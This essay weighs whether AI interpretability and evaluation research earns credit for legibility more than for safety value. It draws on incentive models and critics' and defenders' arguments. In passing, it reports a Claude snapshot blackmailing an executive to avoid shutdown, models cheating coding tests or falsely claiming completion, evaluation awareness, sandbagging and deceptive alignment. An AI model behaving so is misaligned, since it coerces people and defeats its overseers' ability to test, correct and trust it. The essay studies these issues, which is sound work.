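# Whether interpretability and evaluations are rewarded for their legibility more than their safety value

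## Interpretability, evaluations and the claim about legibility

AI safety is the field that tries to lower the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Two of its best-known areas are interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Both produce things that people outside the field can look at, such as a picture, a percentage or a line on a chart. Some researchers complain that this visibility brings the two areas more reward (funding, jobs, publications, citations and attention) than their safety value justifies. The safety value of a piece of work is how much it lowers the chance or severity of serious harm, compared with a world without it. Others answer that people choose these areas because they can make progress there and quickly find their mistakes.

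### Looking inside a model

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and puts them through many layers of simple arithmetic to predict the next word. Training sets some of the numbers used in this arithmetic, called parameters. The model computes the intermediate numbers, called activations, for each prompt. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers can see all of these numbers but do not know what they mean.

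Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart, guess what each part does and test the guess, or they can start with a concept, such as harmfulness, and search for the parts of the network that track it.

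Sparse autoencoders belong to the first approach. Single neurons make poor units of study because each takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites the activations *x* as a sum over a very large stock of "features":

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each *f* is the strength of one feature on the current word. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding *x* and the total size of the *f* terms, so most features stay at zero most of the time. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and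 on average fewer than 300 were active on any one word or word fragment. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian text and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone.

A linear probe is a much older and simpler tool that belongs to the second approach. The researcher collects a model's activations on prompts already labelled, for instance, as harmful or harmless, and fits a simple classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) to separate the two groups. The classifier can then check new prompts. Nanda thinks probes need little enough computation to run every time a company's model answers a user. However, a probe picks up correlations, and does not by itself show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

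Steering helps with that gap. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic turned up the bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes as well as responding to what it reads.

### Testing a model from outside

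An evaluation gives a model prepared tasks or situations and records how it does. Capability tests measure what the model can do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research in the field, lists a family of tests for whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can replicate itself by obtaining its own parameters, securing computing power and creating a copy. A success would show that the agent can do this, but not whether it ever would unprompted. A failure is harder to interpret because a model might underperform on purpose, and the catalogue lists a separate family of tests for that.

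Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has several options. The Decoder describes a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns from company mail that it faces shutdown and that a senior executive is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Such results depend on the model believing the situation is real. Nanda says models are already good at recognising tests and sometimes act differently in them, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

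A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that developers can compare models. MMLU, a familiar example from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share of correct answers. Most benchmarks measure capability, but a propensity test can become a benchmark if enough people adopt it.

The two areas overlap. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), interpretability researchers returned to the blackmail scenario, this time using steering. According to CMOtech US, adding a direction the researchers had labelled "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail, and adding "calm" lowered it. Anyone counting the people or papers in each area has to decide how to classify work like this.

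### What makes an output legible

Legibility here means how easily people outside a line of work can see that it has produced something and judge how good it is. This use of the word comes from James C. Scott, who wrote about states imposing surnames, censuses and standard measures on their populations. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), an influential blog essay, applies the term to arguments whose claims a reader can find, check and dispute without much outside help. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies it to problems. He considers a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to deploy a system while the problem remained unsolved. Leaders may understand a problem well even when the people working on it have nothing to show, so the legibility of a problem should be treated separately from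 the legibility of an output.

The standard display of a feature is a good example of legible output. It shows short text excerpts shaded from white, where the feature is inactive, to orange, where it is most active. If the feature represents a bridge, a reader who knows no linear algebra can see that the bridge's name is shaded orange. Interpretability findings can also make good stories. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* told a general audience how Anthropic's researchers had found Claude planning a rhyme, with the word "rabbit" already active in the model before it began the line ending in that word.

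Evaluation scores are short, which makes it easy to rank models by them even when the scores measure different things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two scores from impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because these are different behaviours and each figure comes from the developer's own documentation, comparing them gives little evidence about which model is more trustworthy.

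A trend line shows how scores change with time or money. An evaluator can plot the scores of successive models by release date so that people who have never seen the test can see the trend. Interpretability has trend lines too. Templeton and colleagues found that the training error of their autoencoders fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, but they cautioned that this error was only a proxy for their goal of finding features that explain the model's behaviour.

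Compare all this with a conceptual argument about why a training method would fail. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a possibility that they named deceptive alignment. Suppose training yields a model with a goal of its own that differs from the goal the developers reward. The argument then needs three conditions:

- the model's goal extends beyond the next adjustment of its parameters;
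- the model has some picture of what training is selecting for;
- it expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Under these conditions, the model serves its own goal best by behaving well until training stops. The paper illustrates this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. The agent runs five times, and training can alter it only after each of the first two runs. If it heads for B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

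Anyone can check that three is more than one, but the grid doesn't show whether real training ever produces a model that meets the conditions. To judge how good the paper is, a funder has to follow a long chain of reasoning or trust somebody who has.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts such cases by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" work, evaluators mainly ask whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they weigh experiments, interpretations and predictions. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, so they have to think and argue. Carlsmith classes the 2019 paper as conceptual research and the tracing of circuits inside Claude as work that resembles normal science. Lowering a model's measured rate of some bad behaviour can count as "number go up". On this scheme, evaluations are generally more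 legible than interpretability, because someone still has to interpret an interpretability result. Legibility can also change over time. He notes that more capable models have made ideas about deceptive alignment easier to test.

Even a clear score has to be interpreted. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests and probe readings, and then judge how much these reveal about the property they care about. An outsider can easily read the score, but that judgement is about as hard to assess as the grid argument.

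### Three things legibility is not

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. Work on a famous mathematical conjecture can be legible without being tractable, because specialists could check a proof but might not find one after a century of effort. A security team at an AI company might make steady progress that outsiders can't see, fixing one weakness after another and publishing nothing. In interpretability and evaluations, legibility and tractability tend to occur together, because outsiders can read the same measurements that researchers use to check whether an idea worked. This is the main reason the dispute is hard to settle.

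Legibility also differs from scientific quality. *Epistemic Legibility* gives the example of a precise figure for England's GDP in 1700, with a named method and a named record, which the author produced by banging on the keyboard. The claim is highly legible and almost certainly false. The bridge feature may be a milder case. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's catchy name gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that weaker activations included other bridges and tourist attractions. Conversely, good judgement can be very hard to display. *Limits to Legibility* contrasts the tree search of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with its neural network. Anyone can write out the search as a sequence of board positions, but the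 network's evaluation of a position condenses a huge number of games into something like a feeling. In Go, the final result vindicates the feeling, but safety researchers seldom get a final result to check their judgement against.

Popularity is part of the reward that legibility supposedly explains, so if "legible" just meant "popular", the charge would be true by definition. Work can also be popular without being legible, or legible without being popular. Forecasts about the future of AI draw large audiences although nobody can check them yet. A probe gives an accuracy figure that anyone can read, but Nanda, who is enthusiastic about probes, still calls them "really boring".

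### The claim in three parts

The charge against interpretability and evaluations bundles together three claims, and each could be true or false on its own.

1. The two areas receive a disproportionate share of the reward that goes to safety research. This is a matter of counting, though it needs a comparison group: a quarter of the money is a lot for one agenda (a line of research with its own problem and methods) among twenty, and not much for one among three.
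2. Their legibility causes this. If the same work had been just as tractable but harder for outsiders to read, it would have received less.
3. The share exceeds what their marginal safety value justifies. Marginal value is what one more researcher or dollar would add. An area can be valuable as a whole and still be a poor place for the next hire, because its best projects already have people on them.

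If the first two hold and the third fails, legibility draws the effort, but the effort is well placed. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay raised this possibility, suggesting that legibility may correlate well with real importance and that the essay could divert scarce talent towards "fruitless navel-gazing". If the first and third hold and the second fails, the areas are too large for some other reason, perhaps because AI companies find the work commercially useful, and a funder who learned to discount attractive charts would not be addressing the cause.

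Critics need all three parts of the claim to hold, so defenders need to refute only one. Defenders can grant the first part and usually dispute the other two, arguing that the growth came from tractability and fast feedback and that it has not gone too far. Nanda's position mostly concerns the third part. He has given up hope of fully understanding a model, but he now sees "a high chance this is a medium big deal" and does not want the field to shrink its investment much.

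The third part is also the hardest to test. Bowkis and colleagues list allocating resources between research directions among the tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. There is therefore no clear way to judge whether legible work gets too many resources, and people of good judgement hold three different positions on it.

- Critics hold that funders, employers and reviewers reward what they can see, and that interpretability and evaluations have therefore grown past the point where extra effort in them does the most for safety.
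- Defenders hold that the two areas attract people because effort there buys real progress and experiments expose mistakes quickly, and that the resulting work is worth its share.
- A third group holds that legibility is part of the safety value, because companies, regulators and other researchers can act only on evidence that they are able to inspect.

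## The critics' case that credit follows visible output

In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them), explains how a research field could fill up with easy work without anybody planning it. He opens with the joke about the drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are doing the same thing. He mostly takes this as given, points doubters to other essays, and tries to explain how it happened.

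### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two recent computer science graduates who are new to the field, each with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. After a few months, Alice understands her problem much better, correctly sees that she is not making progress towards solving it, and leaves for technical governance. Bob has some "toy but tangible outputs" and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If Alice had stayed, her funders might have noticed that she had no results to show and stopped funding her.

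The field rewards Bob because it can easily see that he is making progress on something, though it is very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive. Nobody in the story needs to be cynical for this to happen. Alice is right to leave, Bob may be quite sincere, and the funders just don't want to pay for nothing.

Invented figures can illustrate how strong this filter could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems give up, but only a tenth of those on easy ones do. After three years, about 6 people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. About 85% of the remaining people now work on easy problems, although the newcomers had no preference for them.

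Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might also be the right ones to work on. The filter would produce the same lopsided field either way, so the lopsidedness is no evidence that people are working on the wrong things. Wentworth separately judges that Bob has come no closer to removing any likely bottleneck, but readers who disagree can accept the whole story and still welcome the result. Bob works on debate, so the story applies to interpretability and evaluations only if newcomers to those areas can also produce something tangible within months. That seems plausible for a probe or a new test, but less so for larger projects.

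Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because he sees individual newcomers drift towards easier problems too. His example is Carol, who also studies eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases the tampering would make failures undetectable, so researchers could no longer try something, watch it fail and correct it. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, perhaps by saying that work on the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

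Someone who had weighed the matter carefully might give the same reasons as Carol, so an outsider can't tell whether she is flinching or has made a considered choice. Wentworth expects that if someone talks her out of one reason, she will soon give another, which makes his account of her almost impossible to refute. One later reviewer of the essay complained of "armchair psychologizing". The story of Alice and Bob is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what they are thinking.

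The essay also gives a hypothetical example of selection inside companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI needs a safety strategy, so he consults two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is so difficult that racing is out of the question. The other's views are just barely compatible with racing, and the executive makes a friendlier version of them company policy because they are convenient. An agenda could win a company's support this way without being at all legible, so legibility may not explain every agenda's success.

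Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do see ways into the hard problems, and letting them form a mostly separate community. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* put more weight on temperament, arguing that a field without settled methods needs people willing to remain confused and citing Darwin and Einstein as examples. Another commenter said that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. If so, alignment may be a typical field that Wentworth holds to an unusually high standard, though he would presumably reply that the stakes justify it.

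Legibility may also affect which problems researchers notice before they choose a project. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai suggests that problems leaders and policymakers struggle to understand are probably also obscure to researchers and funders, who therefore neglect them. On this view, most researchers would not have found a hard problem like Alice's.

### People with legible accomplishments

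Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related complaint two years before Wentworth, but about people. *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, is his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The fortieth item argues against hiring celebrated "geniuses" from other fields at $5 million each. Such people have "nice legible accomplishments in fields with tight feedback loops", where anyone can soon tell a good result from a bad one. Yudkowsky doubts that they would do as well in fields without such quick feedback. He also suspects that they chose a field where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.

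In another item on the list, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. If that work also brings funding, he sees no reason for them to take up a more unpleasant project at which they expect to fail. He adds that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

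Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than Wentworth's. If nobody can recognise real progress, even well-meaning funders can't reward it, and funding goes to visible output by default. The claim also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because he says funders could not tell good work from bad without his close supervision, and a reader who doubts his judgement has no independent way to check it. He suggests promising large retrospective payments to anyone who turns out to have produced good work, and keeping these separate from grants to people who might. Someone would still have to judge the work, but they would know more by then.

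### When chasing credit helps

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both treat the pursuit of credit as a problem, but philosophers of science have a well-known argument that it can be a solution. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use method I, which everyone agrees is more promising, or method II. Each chemist sensibly picks method I. But only method II can find the structure, so none of them finds it.

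Kitcher writes p₁(n) for the chance that method I succeeds when n people use it, and p₂(n) for the same chance with method II. Both rise as people join and level off at some ceiling. With N chemists in total, the community does best by choosing the n that maximises

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n),

on the simplifying assumption that the two methods never both succeed. The best answer often puts some people on the weaker method, because the stronger one gains little from its last few recruits.

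Now suppose the chemists are selfish and care only about a prize for whoever finds the structure. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, and a chemist on method I gains by switching to method II whenever

p₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p₁(n) / n.

Crowding is useful here because, as more people choose method I, each person's share of its likely success shrinks, until a less promising method with few competitors looks like the better choice.

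To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose 100 chemists can work on method I, whose chance of success has a ceiling of 50%, or method II, whose ceiling is 25%. On one of Kitcher's curves, a method's chance of success with n people is its ceiling multiplied by 1 − e^(−n/10). The high-minded chemists all use method I and have a 50% chance of success. The prize-seekers settle at about 68 on method I and 32 on method II, giving their community a 74% chance. A perfect planner would put 53 on method I and reach 74.5%, only slightly higher.

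Michael Strevens extended the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to divide resources among research programmes for society's benefit. He thinks the priority rule, which gives the first discoverer the credit and those close behind little, does this especially well.

So the critics have to argue that credit goes to the wrong things, not just that safety researchers chase it. Kitcher's model assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, and credit could be misdirected where that assumption fails. His chemists win the prize by finding the actual structure of the molecule, but safety researchers receive grants and citations long before anyone learns, if anyone ever does, whether their work prevented a disaster.

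Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of credit assumes that rewarded findings replicate, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat the work. That assumption is shaky even in ordinary science. Rewarding only the first to announce a finding also discourages people from checking it, so a field could keep building on a result for some time after it should have stopped.

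The models also assume that every researcher knows how many others are working on each project, an assumption that matters a good deal for AI safety. Muldoon and Weisberg dropped it in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same payoff and the same best chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that chance. Each scientist sat at a random point on a surface and could see only the choices of others within a certain distance. The simulation used a scheme from Strevens that rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success.

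In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, scientists choose between an easier and a harder project, and can see others' choices only within a set distance. At about 24 units, which gave them full information, more chose the harder project. At 12 units most chose the easier one, and below 7 units none chose the harder one. The simulation includes no bias towards visible output, so crowding on the easier agenda could also mean that people don't know how crowded it is. If so, a better public count of who works on what would help more than any change in how funders judge results.

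### A worked example with a visibility weight

Kitcher's reasoning, with just one addition, expresses the critics' charge. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe any real agendas.

Suppose 100 researchers choose between agendas A and B. If n of them work on agenda i, together they produce safety value a_i√n, where a_i measures how valuable the agenda is. Because of the square root, each extra person adds less than the last, so four times as many people produce twice the value. Each researcher receives a reward equal to the average value on their agenda, a_i/√n, multiplied by a visibility weight w_i. A weight of 2 means that outsiders give twice as much credit for the same safety value.

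Researchers move towards the better reward until the two agendas pay the same:

w_A a_A / √n_A = w_B a_B / √n_B

Rearranging and squaring gives the split at which they settle:

n_A / n_B = (w_A a_A / w_B a_B)²

The best split is the one where the next researcher would add equally much on either agenda. One more person on agenda i adds about a_i/(2√n), and setting the two amounts equal gives

n_A / n_B = (a_A / a_B)²

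If the visibility weights are equal, they cancel, and researchers seeking credit divide themselves between the agendas in the best proportion. This is Kitcher's favorable result again, and it is exact here only because of the square root. If the weights differ, their ratio is squared, so when one agenda gets twice the credit for the same value, the ratio of its researchers to the other agenda's is four times what it should be.

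Three sets of numbers lead to the same headcount:

| Situation | Value, a_A : a_B | Visibility, w_A : w_B | Researchers settle at (A/B) | Best split (A/B) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally valuable, A more visible | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 80/20 | 50/50 | about 5% |
| A more valuable, equally visible | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 80/20 | 80/20 | none |
| B more valuable, A far more visible | 1 : 2 | 4 : 1 | 80/20 | 20/80 | 20% |

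If the agendas are equally valuable, the settled split produces √80 + √20, or about 13.4 units, while an even split would have produced 14.1. If B is more valuable, the settled split produces √80 + 2√20, or about 17.9 units, while the best split would have produced 22.4.

An observer who finds 80 people on agenda A therefore cannot tell whether the field has its priorities right or backwards. The three situations differ in how much the next researcher would add on each agenda. That researcher would add twice as much on B as on A when A is twice as visible and no more valuable, and four times as much when A is four times as visible and B is the better agenda. In this model, the ratio always equals the ratio of the visibility weights. But nobody can count marginal value the way they can count people.

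Going by the 5%, even a strong bias would do the field little harm if interpretability were merely overrated compared with equally good alternatives, since the people who crowd into A still do useful work there. A critic who thinks the misallocation is a disaster has to believe something closer to the last row of the table, where the neglected agenda is much better than the popular one. That is a claim about the safety value of particular research, which a theory of incentives can't establish.

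The damage could be larger if an agenda needs a critical mass of people. The square root assumes that the first few people on an agenda achieve a lot. Kitcher also considered agendas where progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as people join. If such an agenda needs 40 people to reach its full promise, the first four achieve less than 3% of it.

Suppose again that there are 100 researchers, and two methods that each need 40 people and have maximum chances of success of 50% and 40%. If everyone works on the first method, each researcher has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone would have a chance of about 0.07%, so nobody switches. The community stays at a 50% chance of success, although splitting roughly in half would give it 90%. Ten people who switched together would each have a chance of about 0.6%, which is better than staying. Kitcher suggested, only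 half in jest, a certain amount of autocracy, with a laboratory director who changes direction and takes the graduate students along.

If the hard problems in AI safety are like this, individual researchers might be sensible to stay with a popular agenda, and the field could remain stuck even if funders stopped caring about visible output. Getting it unstuck would take a funder willing to pay for a whole team at once.

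### Whether interpretability reduces risk

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against the value of interpretability and disagreed with most of the 20 theories of impact that Neel Nanda had listed for it. A theory of impact is an account of how a piece of work would reduce risk.

Segerie begins his essay with something close to a complaint about legibility. He says of Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision, "it's pretty. But I've never seen anybody use it in industry." He admits that such opening remarks rest on feeling and are not real arguments, though the rest of the essay does make arguments. A commenter who had worked at a computer vision company replied that people there used visualisations quite often.

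Segerie's main target is the hope that interpretability will catch deceptive models. He considers this the usual motive for the research, and in 2023 he thought it was out of reach. One version of the hope, which Nanda calls enumerative safety, is to list all the features in a model, or at least all the important ones, and check the list for anything dangerous. Segerie thinks this cannot work. Another version is to reverse-engineer the model completely. In response, he points to how much work researchers had put into explaining how a small model chooses between the names "Mary" and "John" in one kind of sentence. Their explanation still left out why the model was considering those two names.

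Segerie also thinks other methods can give the same protection with less effort. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and he expects that the first systems capable of planning a catastrophe would need to do so. Reading that text would be much easier than decoding the activations. He gives a set of hypotheses along these lines a probability of about 60%, although the researcher who proposed them gave only 20%. A commenter objected that a model need not write down its deception in any legible form. If that is right, reading the text fails in the cases that matter most, and the argument for looking inside the model still holds.

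Segerie also doesn't expect interpretability to help much in predicting future systems. Researchers have tended to explain a capability by studying a model's internals after others had already discovered it from the model's behavior, so he would rather read the latest papers on what models can do. A defender could answer that interpretability is a young science, and that its record so far is weak evidence of what it could do once mature.

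Two of Segerie's arguments would apply even to successful interpretability. The first is that partial success might give developers a false sense of control, so that they release systems they would otherwise have held back. The second is that knowing how models work helps people build stronger ones. He gives the example of the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional prediction at its intermediate layers. Other researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster. If these side effects are large, an interpretability result could have negative safety value even if the science is sound. Segerie gives examples of these effects but does not estimate their size.

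Even if interpretability succeeded completely, people could still misuse AI or race each other. Segerie says that some level of coordination between people would be enough for humanity to survive, but no level of interpretability would be, so he ranks governance and coordination above most technical work. He acknowledges that this argument counts equally against almost every technical agenda. It is therefore not a reason for a researcher who has already decided to do technical work to avoid interpretability in particular.

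Segerie writes that interpretability is "not such a bad egg" but that its opportunity costs can be huge, especially for people at the large AI companies. He thinks too many junior researchers choose it, and he would like a more varied set of people trying to reduce risk. This claim about marginal value is much easier to believe than the one in the essay's title.

The theory of impact he likes best is outreach. Interpretability's absorbing puzzles attract technically gifted people, who might then stay to work on safety. So one of the area's sharpest critics thinks its best feature may be the appeal that other critics complain about. Whether this justifies work on interpretability depends on what the recruits do afterwards. If they all remain in interpretability, their work will mainly serve to attract more recruits.

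In a later review, Segerie said that some of his essay's claims had become incorrect and that sparse autoencoders and related techniques had made him think the agenda more feasible. He still stood by what he had said about the community's priorities, though he gives less evidence for his objection about how many people should do this work than for his other objections.

### Complexity and the record of past methods

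In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author make a narrower criticism. They argue that AI models are the wrong kind of object for mechanistic interpretability, and they say little about deception or coordination.

Large models are complex systems with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly and in complicated ways. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't track individual air molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. People often can't explain their own decisions either. A driver may be unable to say in a sentence why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and his co-author see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning follows steps a human could grasp.

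The critics support this point with an argument about compression. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit in about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, probably the many unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. These omissions are serious for safety because risks often arise in unusual cases.

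The compression argument is a good one against a short explanation of an entire model, but it has less force against a short explanation of one thing the model does. A developer who wants to know whether a model represents a request as harmful does not need to know how it conjugates French verbs. Hendrycks could reply that even a narrow explanation will fail on unusual inputs, and that nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. The dispute would then depend on how often a given method fails, which the compression argument cannot establish.

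The essay says that over about fifteen years, companies and research institutes put talent and millions of dollars into one interpretability method after another. New findings regularly caused excitement, but according to the essay none has held up over time. Its five examples range from 2015 pictures of what single neurons respond to, up to sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results.

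Saliency maps are the critics' strongest example for the charge that research is rewarded for its legibility. These maps, which include methods like Grad-CAM, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, and people found them convincing. Researchers then reported in a 2020 paper that some of the maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the trained model with random values. Those maps looked like explanations but reflected little of what the model had learned. Because the maps were so easy to see, people may have been slower to ask what they showed.

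Hendrycks and his co-author call the returns from mechanistic interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to put fewer resources into it. A critic's chosen list of failures is not a fair sample, and one would also expect failed methods in a science that eventually works. Still, the critics' theory predicts the pattern of excitement followed by disappointment. If people gave credit only for lasting results, a method would have to survive some testing before it attracted wide interest.

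Their essay says that mechanistic interpretability attracts researchers who like neat, complete explanations, and that its standing owes too much to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Either factor could keep an agenda large even if outsiders could not understand its results. The essay is less helpful to the critics on the question of cause, because it does not say that legibility drew people to the field.

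The essay also does not reject interpretability in the wider sense. It recommends representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns across many neurons at once and uses them to change how a model behaves, much as steering does. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is also recommending his own agenda. He may still be right, but the essay is partly a dispute within interpretability about which methods deserve the money. Someone could accept all of its arguments and leave total interpretability funding unchanged.

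### Scores that change no decision

Critics make a similar case against evaluations. A test immediately produces a score that can go into a paper, a chart or a news story, but the test's safety value depends almost entirely on how people act on that score. If a developer would release a model whether it scored 20% or 80% on a test of dangerous skills, the test has not made that release any safer, even if it measures those skills very well.

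A test's safety value is roughly the chance that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the harm that the change avoids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a famous ranking of models has a 1% chance of changing a decision and that the change would avoid 10 units of harm, for an expected value of 0.1 units. A dull internal check on one safeguard might have a 30% chance of prompting a repair that avoids 2 units, for an expected value of 0.6. The internal check is worth six times as much, but nobody outside the company hears of it, so researchers who want jobs and citations would do better to work on the ranking.

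Wentworth's filter applies here too. A researcher who spends a year looking for a test that could settle whether a model is safe to release, and concludes that none is available, has nothing to publish, like Alice. If a colleague, like Bob, gives up on that question and builds a benchmark, developers will quote it and other researchers will cite it, and each citation makes the next grant easier to get. This can happen even if the benchmark is well made and its builder believes it is useful.

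A test can also have negative value if a developer releases a dangerous model because of a reassuring score. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this. He writes that an AI sufficiently aware of its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive observers, including about its intelligence, so observing its behaviour cannot establish any fact it might hide. If he is right, behavioural tests become less informative as models become more dangerous, but their scores remain just as easy to read.

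Yudkowsky argues this from principle and offers no experiment. His argument gives much more reason to doubt reassuring scores than alarming ones, since a deceptive system and a harmless one could both behave well throughout a test.

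## The defenders' case for tractable problems with fast feedback

Few defenders of interpretability and evaluations deny that researchers prefer problems on which they can make progress. Defenders think this preference is mostly sound, because effort should go where it can achieve something, researchers can find mistakes by experiment that they would miss by argument alone, and basic science often proves useful in ways nobody predicted. These arguments do not all support the same research.

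### When to search under the light

A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy, but thought most of the essay reflected Wentworth's taste for the methods of physics, which the average alignment researcher doesn't share.

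The drunk in Wentworth's joke could be right to start at the lamp even if his keys are probably in the park. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that he dropped them under the lamp and an 80% chance that he dropped them in the park. If he searches the right place for a minute, he has a 50% chance of finding them in the light but only a 5% chance in the dark. His first minute of searching therefore has a 10% chance of success under the lamp, compared with 4% in the park. Each fruitless minute under the lamp makes it more likely that the keys are in the park.

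| Minutes already spent under the lamp | Chance the keys are there | Chance of finding them in the next minute, lamp | Chance of finding them in the next minute, park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 6% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The man looking for his keys should search under the lamp for two minutes and then go to the park. In the joke, however, he knows that he lost them in the park, so the chance that they are under the lamp is zero. Wentworth and his reviewer seem to disagree about the equivalent chance for research, which is the chance that the easy problems contain anything humanity needs. Pointing out that a problem is tractable doesn't settle this. Defenders who rely on this calculation should also notice when it is time to move on to harder problems, but researchers who can renew their grants by continuing to work on easy ones have little reason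 to notice.

Problems that can't be tested now can become testable later. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which notes that people theorised about evaluation awareness for years but hardly observed it before 2025. Once models clearly behaved differently under test, researchers could try out ways to prevent it. The team would rather wait than work on a problem with no good test yet, such as detecting deception in future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Waiting is sensible if the problem becomes testable while there is still time to solve it, but Wentworth is worried about problems that don't.

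Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has another reason to take modest gains seriously. In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, he said he strongly believes that success in complex situations follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If x stands for how well prepared the world is, the simplest such curve gives the chance of a good outcome as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

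and a small improvement in x raises P by about P(1 − P) times as much. When the chance of a good outcome is 50%, improving x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. When the chance is 1%, the same improvement adds about 0.1 points.

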